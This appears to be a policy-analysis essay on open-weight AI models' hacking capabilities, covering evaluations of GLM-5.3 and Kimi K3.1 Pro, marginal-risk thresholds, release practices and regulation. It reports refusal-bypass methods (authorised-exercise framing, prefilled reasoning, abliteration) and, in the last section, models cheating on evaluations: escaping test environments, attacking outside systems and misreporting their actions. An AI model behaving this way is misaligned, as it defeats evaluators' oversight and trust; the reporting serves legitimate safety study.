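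These decisions followed the Hugging Face attack and a large jump in the abilities of OpenAI's own models, so they are little evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that an open-weight one had matched. The clause may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3

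Closed developers have been more willing to warn about open-weight models than to cite them as a reason to relax their own safeguards. The most detailed warning is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of GLM-5.3, in which Fasano and colleagues concluded that the model's lax safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". This is a claim about marginal risk, so whether it holds depends on what capabilities attackers already had.

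*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran automated benchmarks on GLM-5.3 and had security researchers work with it, all on isolated systems. On ExploitBench, the Chrome benchmark, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). The difference is too small to show that either model was better.

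The comparison with earlier open-weight models matters more for marginal risk. In July, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 had produced a complete exploit on ExploitBench. Anthropic also used a private benchmark in which a model tries to take control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 never did. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored 0%. With only four successes, GLM-5.3's true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The ExploitBench result is firmer evidence that GLM-5.3 gave attackers something new.

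The experiments with researchers show how little human time an attack might need. One researcher spent less than an hour directing GLM-5.3 while it worked for a day. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer. Another researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model produced a working exploit after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of the researcher's attention. The model's work cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

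A criminal with little training might not do as well, because Anthropic's researchers knew which flaws to choose and could tell when the model was going wrong. To measure how much the model would help a novice, Anthropic would have had to compare novices using it with a group that had only older tools.

Anthropic then tested how hard it was to get past GLM-5.3's refusals. The model refused a plainly malicious request, but complied 64% of the time when the researchers presented the request as an authorised security exercise. When they wrote the beginning of the model's private reasoning for it, the figure rose to 92%. They also tested a copy modified by "abliteration", a technique that alters the weights to remove or weaken refusals, and it complied every time.

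Abliteration cut the model's refusal rate on two of three sets of harmful requests from above 90% to about 3% on one and 2% on the other, while its general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Other developers published altered copies within days of GLM-5.3's launch, so an attacker doesn't need to know how to make one.

Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This difference partly reflects how the companies release their models. Claude's weights are private, so nobody outside Anthropic can abliterate it, but people could try if the weights became public.

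When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it argued for wide access to cyber-defence tools and said it had added several layers of protection, according to Baptista and Chen. These included systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, but only the training remains in a private copy of the model.

Anthropic's results give some support to Z.ai's argument about defenders. The researchers used GLM-5.3 to find flaws in the browser and in wireless and graphics drivers, and reported the browser flaws to the browser's maintainer. Anthropic also says such capabilities can help people secure their systems.

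Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion beyond its rivalry with Z.ai. According to The Decoder, Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public when they pressed for limits on Chinese rivals. Restrictions on open-weight models could make those shares worth more. Separate tests by CAISI and Epoch AI make the findings about GLM-5.3's abilities fairly secure, but Anthropic's view of how much blame Z.ai deserves has less independent support.

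### What GLM-5.3 changes for a closed developer

Anthropic's assessment weakens the marginal-risk case for restricting Mythos Preview. If anyone can download GLM-5.3 and it builds exploits about as often as Mythos Preview, keeping Mythos Preview from an attacker prevents much less harm than it did in April.

The argument doesn't extend to the newest closed models. Kumari reports that CAISI estimated GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier on its hacking tests, in a comparison that included models available only to vetted users. Z.ai's own scores also show a large gap on one test, ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

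On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, the gap had disappeared, with GLM-5.3 scoring 84.5% and Mythos 5 scoring 83.8%. If these figures are right, a safeguard that stops Mythos 5 from finding flaws prevents little, but one that stops it from turning flaws into attacks still prevents a good deal. Separate results for each skill would therefore be more useful to closed developers than a single figure for the lag, since they can set a classifier to block exploit-writing but allow searches for bugs.

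A strong open-weight model can also be a reason to give defenders more access to closed models. Once attackers have such a model, a hospital or software maintainer without anything equally good is worse off than before. OpenAI wrote in October that defenders had a brief advantage and should get advanced AI before offensive capabilities spread. On the day it released GPT-6 Cyber, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to every customer approved for its advanced security work. CNA doesn't link that decision to GLM-5.3, but stronger open-weight models would justify this kind of change, which widens access for customers the company has checked and keeps the safeguards for everyone else.

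### Checking a threshold against what happens

When an open-weight model exceeds a closed developer's threshold, its release is an unplanned test of that threshold. The developer has said that a model this capable is too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and now one is available without them. If months pass without harm, the threshold may be too low.

GLM-5.3 is a good candidate for such a check. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that automates the discovery and exploitation of important flaws, and GLM-5.3 found and exploited such flaws in a browser with very little human help. Its weights had been public for at least ten weeks by early December 2026.

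But a quiet period is weak evidence about rare disasters. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If events of this kind happen at random, the chance of seeing none is:

chance of no event = e^(−rate × time)

Suppose a model enables one such attack every ten years on average. The chance of no attack in the first six months is about 95%. Even if the rate were two attacks a year, there would still be about a 37% chance of six months without one. A developer that raised its threshold after six months without an attack would be relying mostly on luck.

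Smaller attacks are common enough to count, so their absence would be stronger evidence, but they are hard to find out about. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-backed group had used Claude in a largely automated campaign against about 30 targets, described in OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack*. Anthropic could discover the campaign because the attackers were using its service. Similarly, when OpenAI says it is seeing more attempts at misuse, it means misuse of its own models. Z.ai can't see how people use a copy of GLM-5.3 on someone else's server.

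When open-weight models are misused, investigators usually have to start with evidence from the victim. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the security company Dream found in August 2026 that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The case shows that people outside the developer can sometimes detect such misuse, but not how much the AI helped or whether the attackers could have done the same with ordinary tools.

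Counts of reported misuse will therefore overstate how often closed models are misused relative to open ones. A developer who sees 50 reports involving closed models and two involving open ones might conclude that open weights had caused little trouble, when open models could easily have been misused more often.

Harm may also take time to happen or be noticed. A group that breaks into a company might steal files for months before anyone notices, and a criminal with a new tool may need time to work out how to make money from it. Defenders may also have prevented some attacks by acting on warnings, in which case the threshold was about right. OpenAI partly allows for this in its framework by saying that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards even if the harm has never happened.

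The check would work better if developers recorded in advance how many more attacks they expect in the year after an open-weight model passes their threshold, and what signs of AI use investigators should find. Firms that clean up after break-ins could then report how often they saw those signs before and after the release. A clear rise would support the threshold. A year of careful searching that found no rise would be a fair reason to reconsider it, though an absence of headlines alone would not be.

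### When each release excuses the next

If developers compare each model only with what is already public, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. In the invented example, the open model gives attackers a 3% success rate and the closed model 4%. The closed developer drops its safeguards because its model adds only one point. The baseline is now 4%, and another company uses the same reasoning to release a model that raises it to 5%. After ten such releases have raised the rate from 4%, one point at a time, attackers succeed 14% of the time, which is 14 times their original rate.

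OpenAI's conditions would slow this process but not stop it. One extra point might not count as a meaningful increase in overall risk, especially if the company compares it with the level of risk a month earlier. The promise to stay more protective than the other developer also adds little protection when the other model is open-weight. Anyone can remove that model's refusals, so even a weak safeguard on a closed model would be stronger. The requirement to announce the change is probably the most useful of the three conditions, because it gives critics and governments a chance to object.

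thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review of the document, noted that other companies shared several of the faults he found in it, and added: "Reality does not grade on a curve." A biological weapon made with a model's help would kill as many people whether or not a rival's model could have given the same help.

One answer is an absolute limit on the success rate. If the limit is 5%, a model that raises the rate by just one point, from 5% to 6%, fails. This rule is weaker when a company that never agreed to it publishes the weights of a model that gives 8%. A closed developer that keeps to the limit then prevents only attacks by people who can't use the open model, and it may be withholding a good tool from defenders. So the limit has to cover both kinds of developer. OpenAI has called for international standards with agreed baselines for safeguards and says the discussions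 must include open and closed models (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*), but no such standard yet binds Z.ai or Moonshot.

Independent measurement would at least stop companies from choosing a convenient baseline. Marginal risk is often a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the tests in the example are accurate to within one percentage point either way, the open model's true rate is between 2% and 4% and the closed model's is between 3% and 5%. The closed model could be adding three points, or it could be slightly less useful to attackers than the open one. A company that wants to relax its safeguards has an incentive to prefer the second reading. A government tester has less to gain from either, which is a good reason for CAISI or UK AISI to supply the comparison. But accurate measurements can't prevent a long series of small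 but real increases in risk.

Counting the total risk deals with that problem more directly. A developer that wanted to lower its safeguards would have to publish the increase in risk since a fixed date as well as the increase over the latest open model. OpenAI's biology threshold already measures from 2021, and the same date could apply to decisions about safeguards. In the example, the first and last companies would each report a one-point increase over the latest open model, but the first would also report an increase of three points since the fixed date, and the last an increase of 13.

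If the total risk is large but the marginal risk is small, one closed developer can do little to reduce the danger by holding back. Governments would then have more reason to strengthen defences or seek limits on the next open release, and less reason to expect closed companies' safeguards to keep the public safe.

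## Whether results change how later open models are released

A developer can't recall an open-weight model, but it usually publishes another within months. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking that November, Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Moonshot had three months between the last two releases, enough time to read testers' findings and change its plans.

Successive models are often closely related, which makes test results from an earlier model more useful. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with far more post-training, the later stage in which a developer improves a model that already works. Any dangerous skill that testers found in K3 was therefore likely to appear in K3.1 Pro unless Moonshot acted to prevent this.

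Attackers can keep using K3 even after a safer successor is released, but the successor can stop the danger from growing. Preventing a large jump in the dangerous capabilities anyone can download would be worth much more than a test costs.

### What Moonshot removed

K3.1 Pro is the best-documented case of a developer deliberately weakening an open-weight model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a newsletter article written with AI help, Moonshot noticed during development that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws with more post-training. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

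Moonshot then measured the effect with its own unpublished test. The tasks use recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the normal protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program, a short hint and three attempts to run arbitrary code on the target.

The table gives Moonshot's scores for this test and two other tests of exploit-writing, except for K3's ExploitBench score, which CAISI measured in July, probably with a different setup. Moonshot's scores come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

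| Model | Moonshot's own test | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 32% | – |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | – | – |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 74.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 54.4% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | – | – |
| Three leading US closed models | – | 83.0% to 100% | 30.4% to 42.4% |

The removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's test by 9.5 points, but the released model still scored almost 48 points more than K3, about five-sixths of the improvement it would have made without the removal. Many of the skills needed to write an exploit, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why a program crashes, are also used in ordinary programming, and Moonshot did not want to remove those. K3.1 Pro also started with whatever abilities K3 already had.

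Even the 9.5-point difference may be partly due to chance. All five scores on Moonshot's test match a whole number of tasks out of 21: 7 for K3, 12 for GLM-5.3, 17 for the released K3.1 Pro, 18 for DeepSeek and 19 for the version without the removal. If the test has 21 tasks, the released model solved two fewer than the version without the removal, which could easily happen by chance. If it has 42, the difference is four tasks, which is still not convincing.

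An attacker can also make up for some of the model's lost skill by trying more often. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a score of 81% within three attempts would mean about 43% per attempt. Five attempts would then succeed about 94% of the time, which is higher than the unweakened version's score within three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but they are easy to make on a private copy.

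### Staying behind the closed models

Moonshot aims not to extend the "absolute frontier", meaning the ability of the best model, open or closed. This limit is fairly loose. Moonshot argues that cyber capability in open weights should spread gradually, and that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. According to Maier, Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The closed models in Moonshot's table came out in September, less than two months before the announcement, so it must have meant older ones.

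The distance isn't large on every benchmark. Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that K3.1 Pro came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important one, despite the removal.

Criminals who can't use the closed models care more about the best model they can download. In September, CAISI had ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking, and K3.1 Pro beat it on all three tests in the table. Moonshot can keep to its aim and still give attackers a better model than they had before.

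The comparison with DeepSeek is more favorable to Moonshot. K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Moonshot's test, but would have scored higher without the removal. If those results are right, the removal kept K3.1 Pro from setting a new record for open-weight models on that test. Moonshot's table has no DeepSeek scores for the other two tests, so it is hard to say whether this holds more generally.

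The limit also rises whenever a closed developer releases a better model, and closed developers' promises about marginal risk weaken in the same way. ExploitBench no longer provides any limit, because GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and no open-weight model can score higher. A company that wants this aim to restrain it needs harder tests or a fixed limit that doesn't depend on its competitors.

### Whether fine-tuning restores the skill

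Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence lets people fine-tune the model and redistribute it. Someone who wants to restore the missing skill could train the model on security exercises and published exploits from the internet. The main obstacle is the model's size. IT之家 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes in a heavily compressed form, so the work suits a well-funded group with rented servers. But one such group could share the result with everyone else.

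Published attempts to do this with K3.1 Pro are hard to find. Outside testers have looked at its refusals instead. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found the refusals easy to bypass, but that doesn't show how well the model can hack or whether more training would make it better at hacking.

Moonshot's comparison suggests that restoring exactly the material Moonshot removed would raise the model's score on Moonshot's test by about 9.5 points. Training aimed specifically at hacking might raise it further.

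Research on other models suggests that the effects of filtering training data can last, at least in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including researchers at UK AISI, removed material about biological threats from the training data of small language models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, far more than models protected by other methods, but they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. In UK AISI's later work on protein models, however, the effects of filtering didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning.

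The biology result may not carry over to hacking. A model can be excellent at programming without knowing any virology, so a developer can remove the virology and lose little, but removing everything useful for exploits would ruin the model's ability to program. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered the data from the start of training, while Moonshot began with a finished model.

A good experiment for CAISI or UK AISI would be to train K3.1 Pro on public security exercises and report how much its scores rise and how much the training costs. They don't need Moonshot's permission because the weights are public. If a few thousand dollars restored the skill, Moonshot and its competitors would know that filtering at this stage isn't worth relying on for their next models.

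### Why Moonshot might have done it

Maier's summary of Moonshot's cyber section doesn't mention any government test. Moonshot did report a score on ExploitBench, which CAISI and UK AISI had used to test K3 in July, but Z.ai had also reported one for GLM-5.3 in August, so the benchmark may simply have become standard.

The British institute's tests gave Moonshot some bad publicity. Constantin reports that in August K3 drew attention for escaping from a test environment and looking up a benchmark's answers online. Ding and Anderson say in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the environment belonged to UK AISI. A company might well respond to such a story by making its next model less alarming, though removing exploit data is an odd way to stop a model from cheating.

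Moonshot also had reasons to worry about Washington. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling an Anthropic model. Making K3.1 Pro worse at hacking doesn't address either accusation, but it removes one argument for the restrictions American officials considered that month. The company has a lot to lose from sanctions. Lianhe Zaobao's *月之暗面发布K3模型首个重大升级 降低网络攻击能力* reports that it was recently valued at about $50 billion and plans to sell shares in Hong Kong in early 2027.

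The Chinese government is another possible source of pressure. About a week before Moonshot's announcement, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws, according to The Indian Express. Under the draft, language models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad, Ding and Anderson report. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before the draft came out, so the published text can't have caused the removal, though the company may have known the proposal was coming.

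Other Chinese developers made similar changes around the same time. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. No Tencent model appears in the public record of British and American government tests, so Tencent wasn't responding to a bad result of its own. An industry-wide cause, such as the coming Chinese rules, explains the pattern better than the assessment of K3 does.

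The developers may also believe what they say about the danger. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models were nearly skilled enough at hacking to do real harm. A month earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

Government testing probably added to this general concern, but there is no good evidence that a particular result changed K3.1 Pro. The institutes could find out more by asking developers. UK AISI, for example, could send each developer its findings and follow up at the next release with a few questions about what had changed, and even partial answers would help.

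### The days before the weights come out

Moonshot sells access to its models for a short time before it publishes the weights. K3 went online on 16 July 2026, the two institutes published their assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. K3.1 Pro went online on 23 October, and its weights came out on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the K3.1 Pro weights are on Hugging Face.

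During this interval, K3 was effectively closed. Outside developers couldn't inspect, modify or run it themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted on launch day. Moonshot could still have delayed or withheld the weights, so a test during this time could have influenced their release as much as a pre-launch test of an ordinary closed model could influence its launch.

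Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives a reason other than safety for the interval. It says the company was using the time to settle technical details with the firms that would host the model and the people who maintain open-source software for running it.

A tester with hosted access can measure the model's skills, run it on a cyber range and see which requests it refuses. But the tester has to send every question to the developer's servers, which is a problem if the questions are secret. The developer's safeguards or usage limits can also distort the results. Most importantly, the tester can't fine-tune the model or remove its refusals, which are the first things a serious attacker might do with a private copy.

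Eleven days is also too short for a full assessment, and the institutes managed only a preliminary report on K3. If the developers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking had waited five or six weeks to release the weights, CAISI's fuller reports on those models would have come out first.

The one test published during such an interval had no visible effect on the release. Moonshot released K3's weights on the promised day, although the institutes had found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, as TechInformed reports. Moonshot could reasonably have replied that K3 was well behind the best closed models. Neither institute published anything about K3.1 Pro before its weights came out.

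A developer could avoid most of the technical limits by giving a tester the weights early, under a promise of secrecy. The tester could then try fine-tuning while the developer could still delay the release. Moonshot might not want to hand unpublished weights to an American agency during a dispute about chips and copying. An institute in another country that both sides trust, or a private testing company, might be easier to accept.

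### What would make a developer wait

Testing a model for longer before publishing its weights costs the developer money. Three days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the customers Moonshot can't. These companies may also bring Moonshot revenue, because the K3.1 Pro licence requires any company that offers the model as a service and earns more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

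A developer that delays a release for testing also risks losing attention to a competitor that doesn't. This is a good reason to apply any waiting period to all developers and to limit it to models that might add a new danger. For example, developers could agree to wait six weeks whenever a model beats the best available open-weight model on an agreed hacking test. Most releases wouldn't meet this condition and could go ahead immediately. The tester would have to finish within the six weeks, or developers would soon stop cooperating.

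After publication, many users will depend on hosting companies, and Moonshot's licence could require the larger ones to screen requests for obvious attacks. At present, the conditions that Metro Libre describes are commercial and are about payment and displaying the Kimi name. A criminal with a private copy would ignore any licence, but a safety condition for hosts would at least make hosted copies, the easiest way to use the model, less useful for attacks.

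### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of its open-weight model gpt-oss is the clearest example of existing open models influencing a new release. On 12 July 2025, the company postponed the model indefinitely, and chief executive Sam Altman said it needed more safety tests, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, along with the study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

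OpenAI assumed that someone would alter gpt-oss, so it did so first, training the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. It called this method malicious fine-tuning. The biology training gave the model access to a web browser, and the hacking training used contest puzzles that are solved by breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

The company then compared the altered model with its closed model o3 and with open-weight models, including some from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its High threshold in both areas. It might have been slightly better at biology than the existing open models, but not by enough to change much. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish.

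OpenAI's method was stricter than necessary in one respect, because it compared a version of gpt-oss trained for harm with open models that mostly had no such training. An attacker could have altered those models too, so the real difference between gpt-oss and its competitors was probably smaller than the one OpenAI measured.

The comparison with o3 matters because it tied the decision to a fixed limit. If a new model only had to avoid being much more dangerous than those already available, it would pass far more easily now that GLM-5.3 is among them.

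OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and decided what counted as a pass, although outside experts reviewed its method. Its study shows that results can affect an open release when the developer wants them to. It is weaker evidence about the effect of government tests, which OpenAI didn't need.

Moonshot's work on K3.1 Pro falls short of this standard. Moonshot tested the model as released and a version trained with the removed data, but Maier describes no attempt to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. Most Chinese developers publish even less. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, of which only 3.6%, about 31, had published safety results.

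### Rules for the next release

The European Union's AI Act places the strongest legal duties on developers. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation requirements, but they lose that exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training takes more than 10^25 calculations. They must then test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

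K3.1 Pro probably passes that limit. A common estimate of training effort is:

calculations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. Training it on about 16 trillion tokens would take 10^25 calculations. Moonshot trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and K3.1 Pro had a lot of training on top of K3's.

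Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning a model to restore a hacking skill would take far less. The original developer therefore has to consider such changes before publishing the model, because the people who make them will rarely take on those duties.

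China has mostly regulated online services offered inside the country, so its companies could publish weights on foreign sites with few restrictions, but that is changing. In September 2026 a Chinese standards committee issued a new version of its AI safety framework, which warned for the first time that the most powerful models could bypass their safeguards and resist being switched off. In early November the country's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

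The draft export controls could have a greater effect than any of these. If Chinese officials count publishing weights as an export, a company couldn't comply by blocking foreign users, since anyone can download the files. It would have to weaken the model or keep it closed. But the draft is partly meant to keep a national advantage. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees AI's hacking ability as a strategic asset. A government with that motive might keep the best models in the country without caring much whether a weaker one helps criminals.

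DeepSeek said in late 2026 that it may stop publishing the weights of a model that matches or exceeds the frontier in a dangerous area, unless its own analysis documents a margin of safety. The four areas it named are cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. This rule is stricter than Moonshot's aim, because a model that only equals the best closed one could fail it. But DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, and it keeps the analysis internal, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had followed the rule.

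*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), by Casper and colleagues from UK AISI and elsewhere, lists 16 unsolved problems, from filtering training data to tracking how people use models after release. It also calls for developers to be open about their methods and test results as well as their weights. Maier suggests a less demanding step that developers could take now, which is to publish a comparison like Moonshot's, with and without the removed data. Adding a fine-tuned version would show how much of the protection an attacker could undo, and a government tester could repeat the comparison as soon as the weights were public.

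## How far the test results can be relied on

Every use of post-release evaluation depends on accurate results, but the same error matters more for some uses than for others. If a test makes every model look somewhat weaker than it is, an adopter can still use it to choose between two models, because their order stays the same. But the same test could lead a network defender to conclude that an attack is not yet possible when it is.

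Most known errors make open-weight models look less capable than they would be in a determined attacker's hands. In comparisons with closed models, some errors make open-weight models look relatively weaker than they are and others make them look relatively stronger.

### Why scores can be too low

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance by, for example, testing different instructions, giving it better tools or letting it work for longer. UK AISI made no special effort to do this for its July 2026 comparison, and thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models. The size of the underestimate is a guess, since measuring it would require that extra work. UK AISI has also warned that software bugs sometimes stop a model from finishing a task it could otherwise do.

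A model's trained refusals can also lower its score. CAISI left them in place when it tested GLM-5.2, although attackers can remove them. This probably had little effect on the hacking scores, because GLM-5.2 never refused to work on an exploit. But OpenAI's gpt-oss, as released, scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them. An adopter may well want to know how the model behaves as released, but someone assessing the risk of misuse needs a test of the model with its refusals removed.

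Token limits can hide even more of a model's ability. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the longest hacking task each model could complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased this from about 2 hours to about 14 for the best models.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and the model fails tasks it might have finished. No model UK AISI tested could complete "The Last Ones", its simulated company network, with a limit below 30 million tokens. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual limit.

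An attacker could easily afford the higher limit. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, puts the average cost of a 50-million-token run at about $10 and the maximum below $60. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the last few points cost the most. Even so, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000 at the average price.

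Low token limits may hide how dangerous models are more than they distort estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. When UK AISI repeated its comparison with 50 million tokens, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the same closed models as before. But newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the estimated lag might not hold up as well in the next comparison.

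The two institutes also count tokens differently, so CAISI's limit of one million "weighted" tokens for some tasks can allow a longer run than UK AISI's lower limit of 2.5 million tokens. CAISI counts output in full and new input at 23%, then adds 2% of all input, including text the model rereads. If a model writes 300,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which one million are new, CAISI would count 930,000 and let it continue. UK AISI's lower limit would have ended the same run much earlier.

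### How results age

After a test, other people can train an open-weight model further, connect it to better tools or run it for longer. An early result is therefore a lower bound on what they can eventually do with the weights.

Further training has produced the largest known gains. GLM-5.2 never produced a complete exploit on ExploitBench, but after Z.ai fine-tuned it into GLM-5.3, it regularly did. Moonshot more than doubled Kimi K3's score on the company's own hacking test by training it further. Most attackers couldn't match this work, so these cases show what experts could achieve by training the weights further.

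Improving the software around a model is cheaper than improving the model itself. According to Infosecurity Magazine, A Security used a system of four cooperating agents for the website test in which GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept up with closed models. The published scores don't separate the models' own skill from what the system added. Still, models may rank differently in the more elaborate setup an attacker would use than in a simple government one.

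Studies that follow one set of open weights for a year and measure the total gain are hard to find. UK AISI's work on token limits comes closest, but it measures only one source of improvement and covers leading models, which are usually closed.

### Comparing open and closed models

For the capability tests, CAISI and UK AISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. This is the right way to measure the lag, because it compares what the models can do, but it exaggerates how much more an attacker can get from a closed model today. In a hypothetical case, a closed model can build 20 exploits but its classifiers block 18, while an open-weight model can build five and nothing blocks them. The tests would show the closed model building four times as many exploits, but an attacker would get only two from it and five from the open-weight model.

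GLM-5.2's scores on ExploitBench show how much results can vary between official reports. CAISI's own assessment put the score at 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, published six days later, put it at 24%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the more precise figure of 24.4%. If the later figure has a similar margin, chance alone would rarely produce a three-point difference. The institutes probably changed something in the setup, but they don't say what in the joint assessment.

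The scores for closed models differed much more. CAISI's highest was 57.2%, for Mythos Preview. In the joint assessment, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, but Shen notes that the institutes did not name them. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the increase came from newer models and how much from a new setup.

Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 by about 8 points on one figure and 11 on the other, so their ranking seems reliable. However, NIST based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on this benchmark alone.

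Small choices about how to run a model also affect its scores. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a set of instructions that Z.ai had written. On most of those tests, the leading models differed by less than that. Using the compressed version of GLM-5.2 probably affected the results less, since CAISI got the same scores as Z.ai on two benchmarks. But both benchmarks have short answers, so they wouldn't reveal small errors that build up during a long attack.

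The choice of hosting company can also make open-weight models look worse. Poor hosting may inflate the measured gap, according to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on servers it controlled. UK AISI used outside hosts, so the lag it measured could be slightly too long.

### Contamination and cheating

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, makes the lag look shorter. An open-weight model is newer than the closed model it matches, so a published test has had more time to enter its training data. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. But the two groups had no benchmarks in common, so the private ones may also have tested skills that open-weight models lack.

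A model can also cheat during the test. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as breaking the rules or leaving the permitted area to reach a goal by a shortcut. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't part of the task, and probed the testing software for answers. In one case, UK AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's systems.

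All five models in the published results cheated in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often.

UK AISI found these attempts with an AI monitor that read each model's reasoning and actions, but says the monitor may have missed some. Asking the models didn't work well, because they often failed to admit what they had done or described it as allowed. UK AISI staff also read the records of its published capability tests by hand, and they know of no successful cheating that affected the scores.

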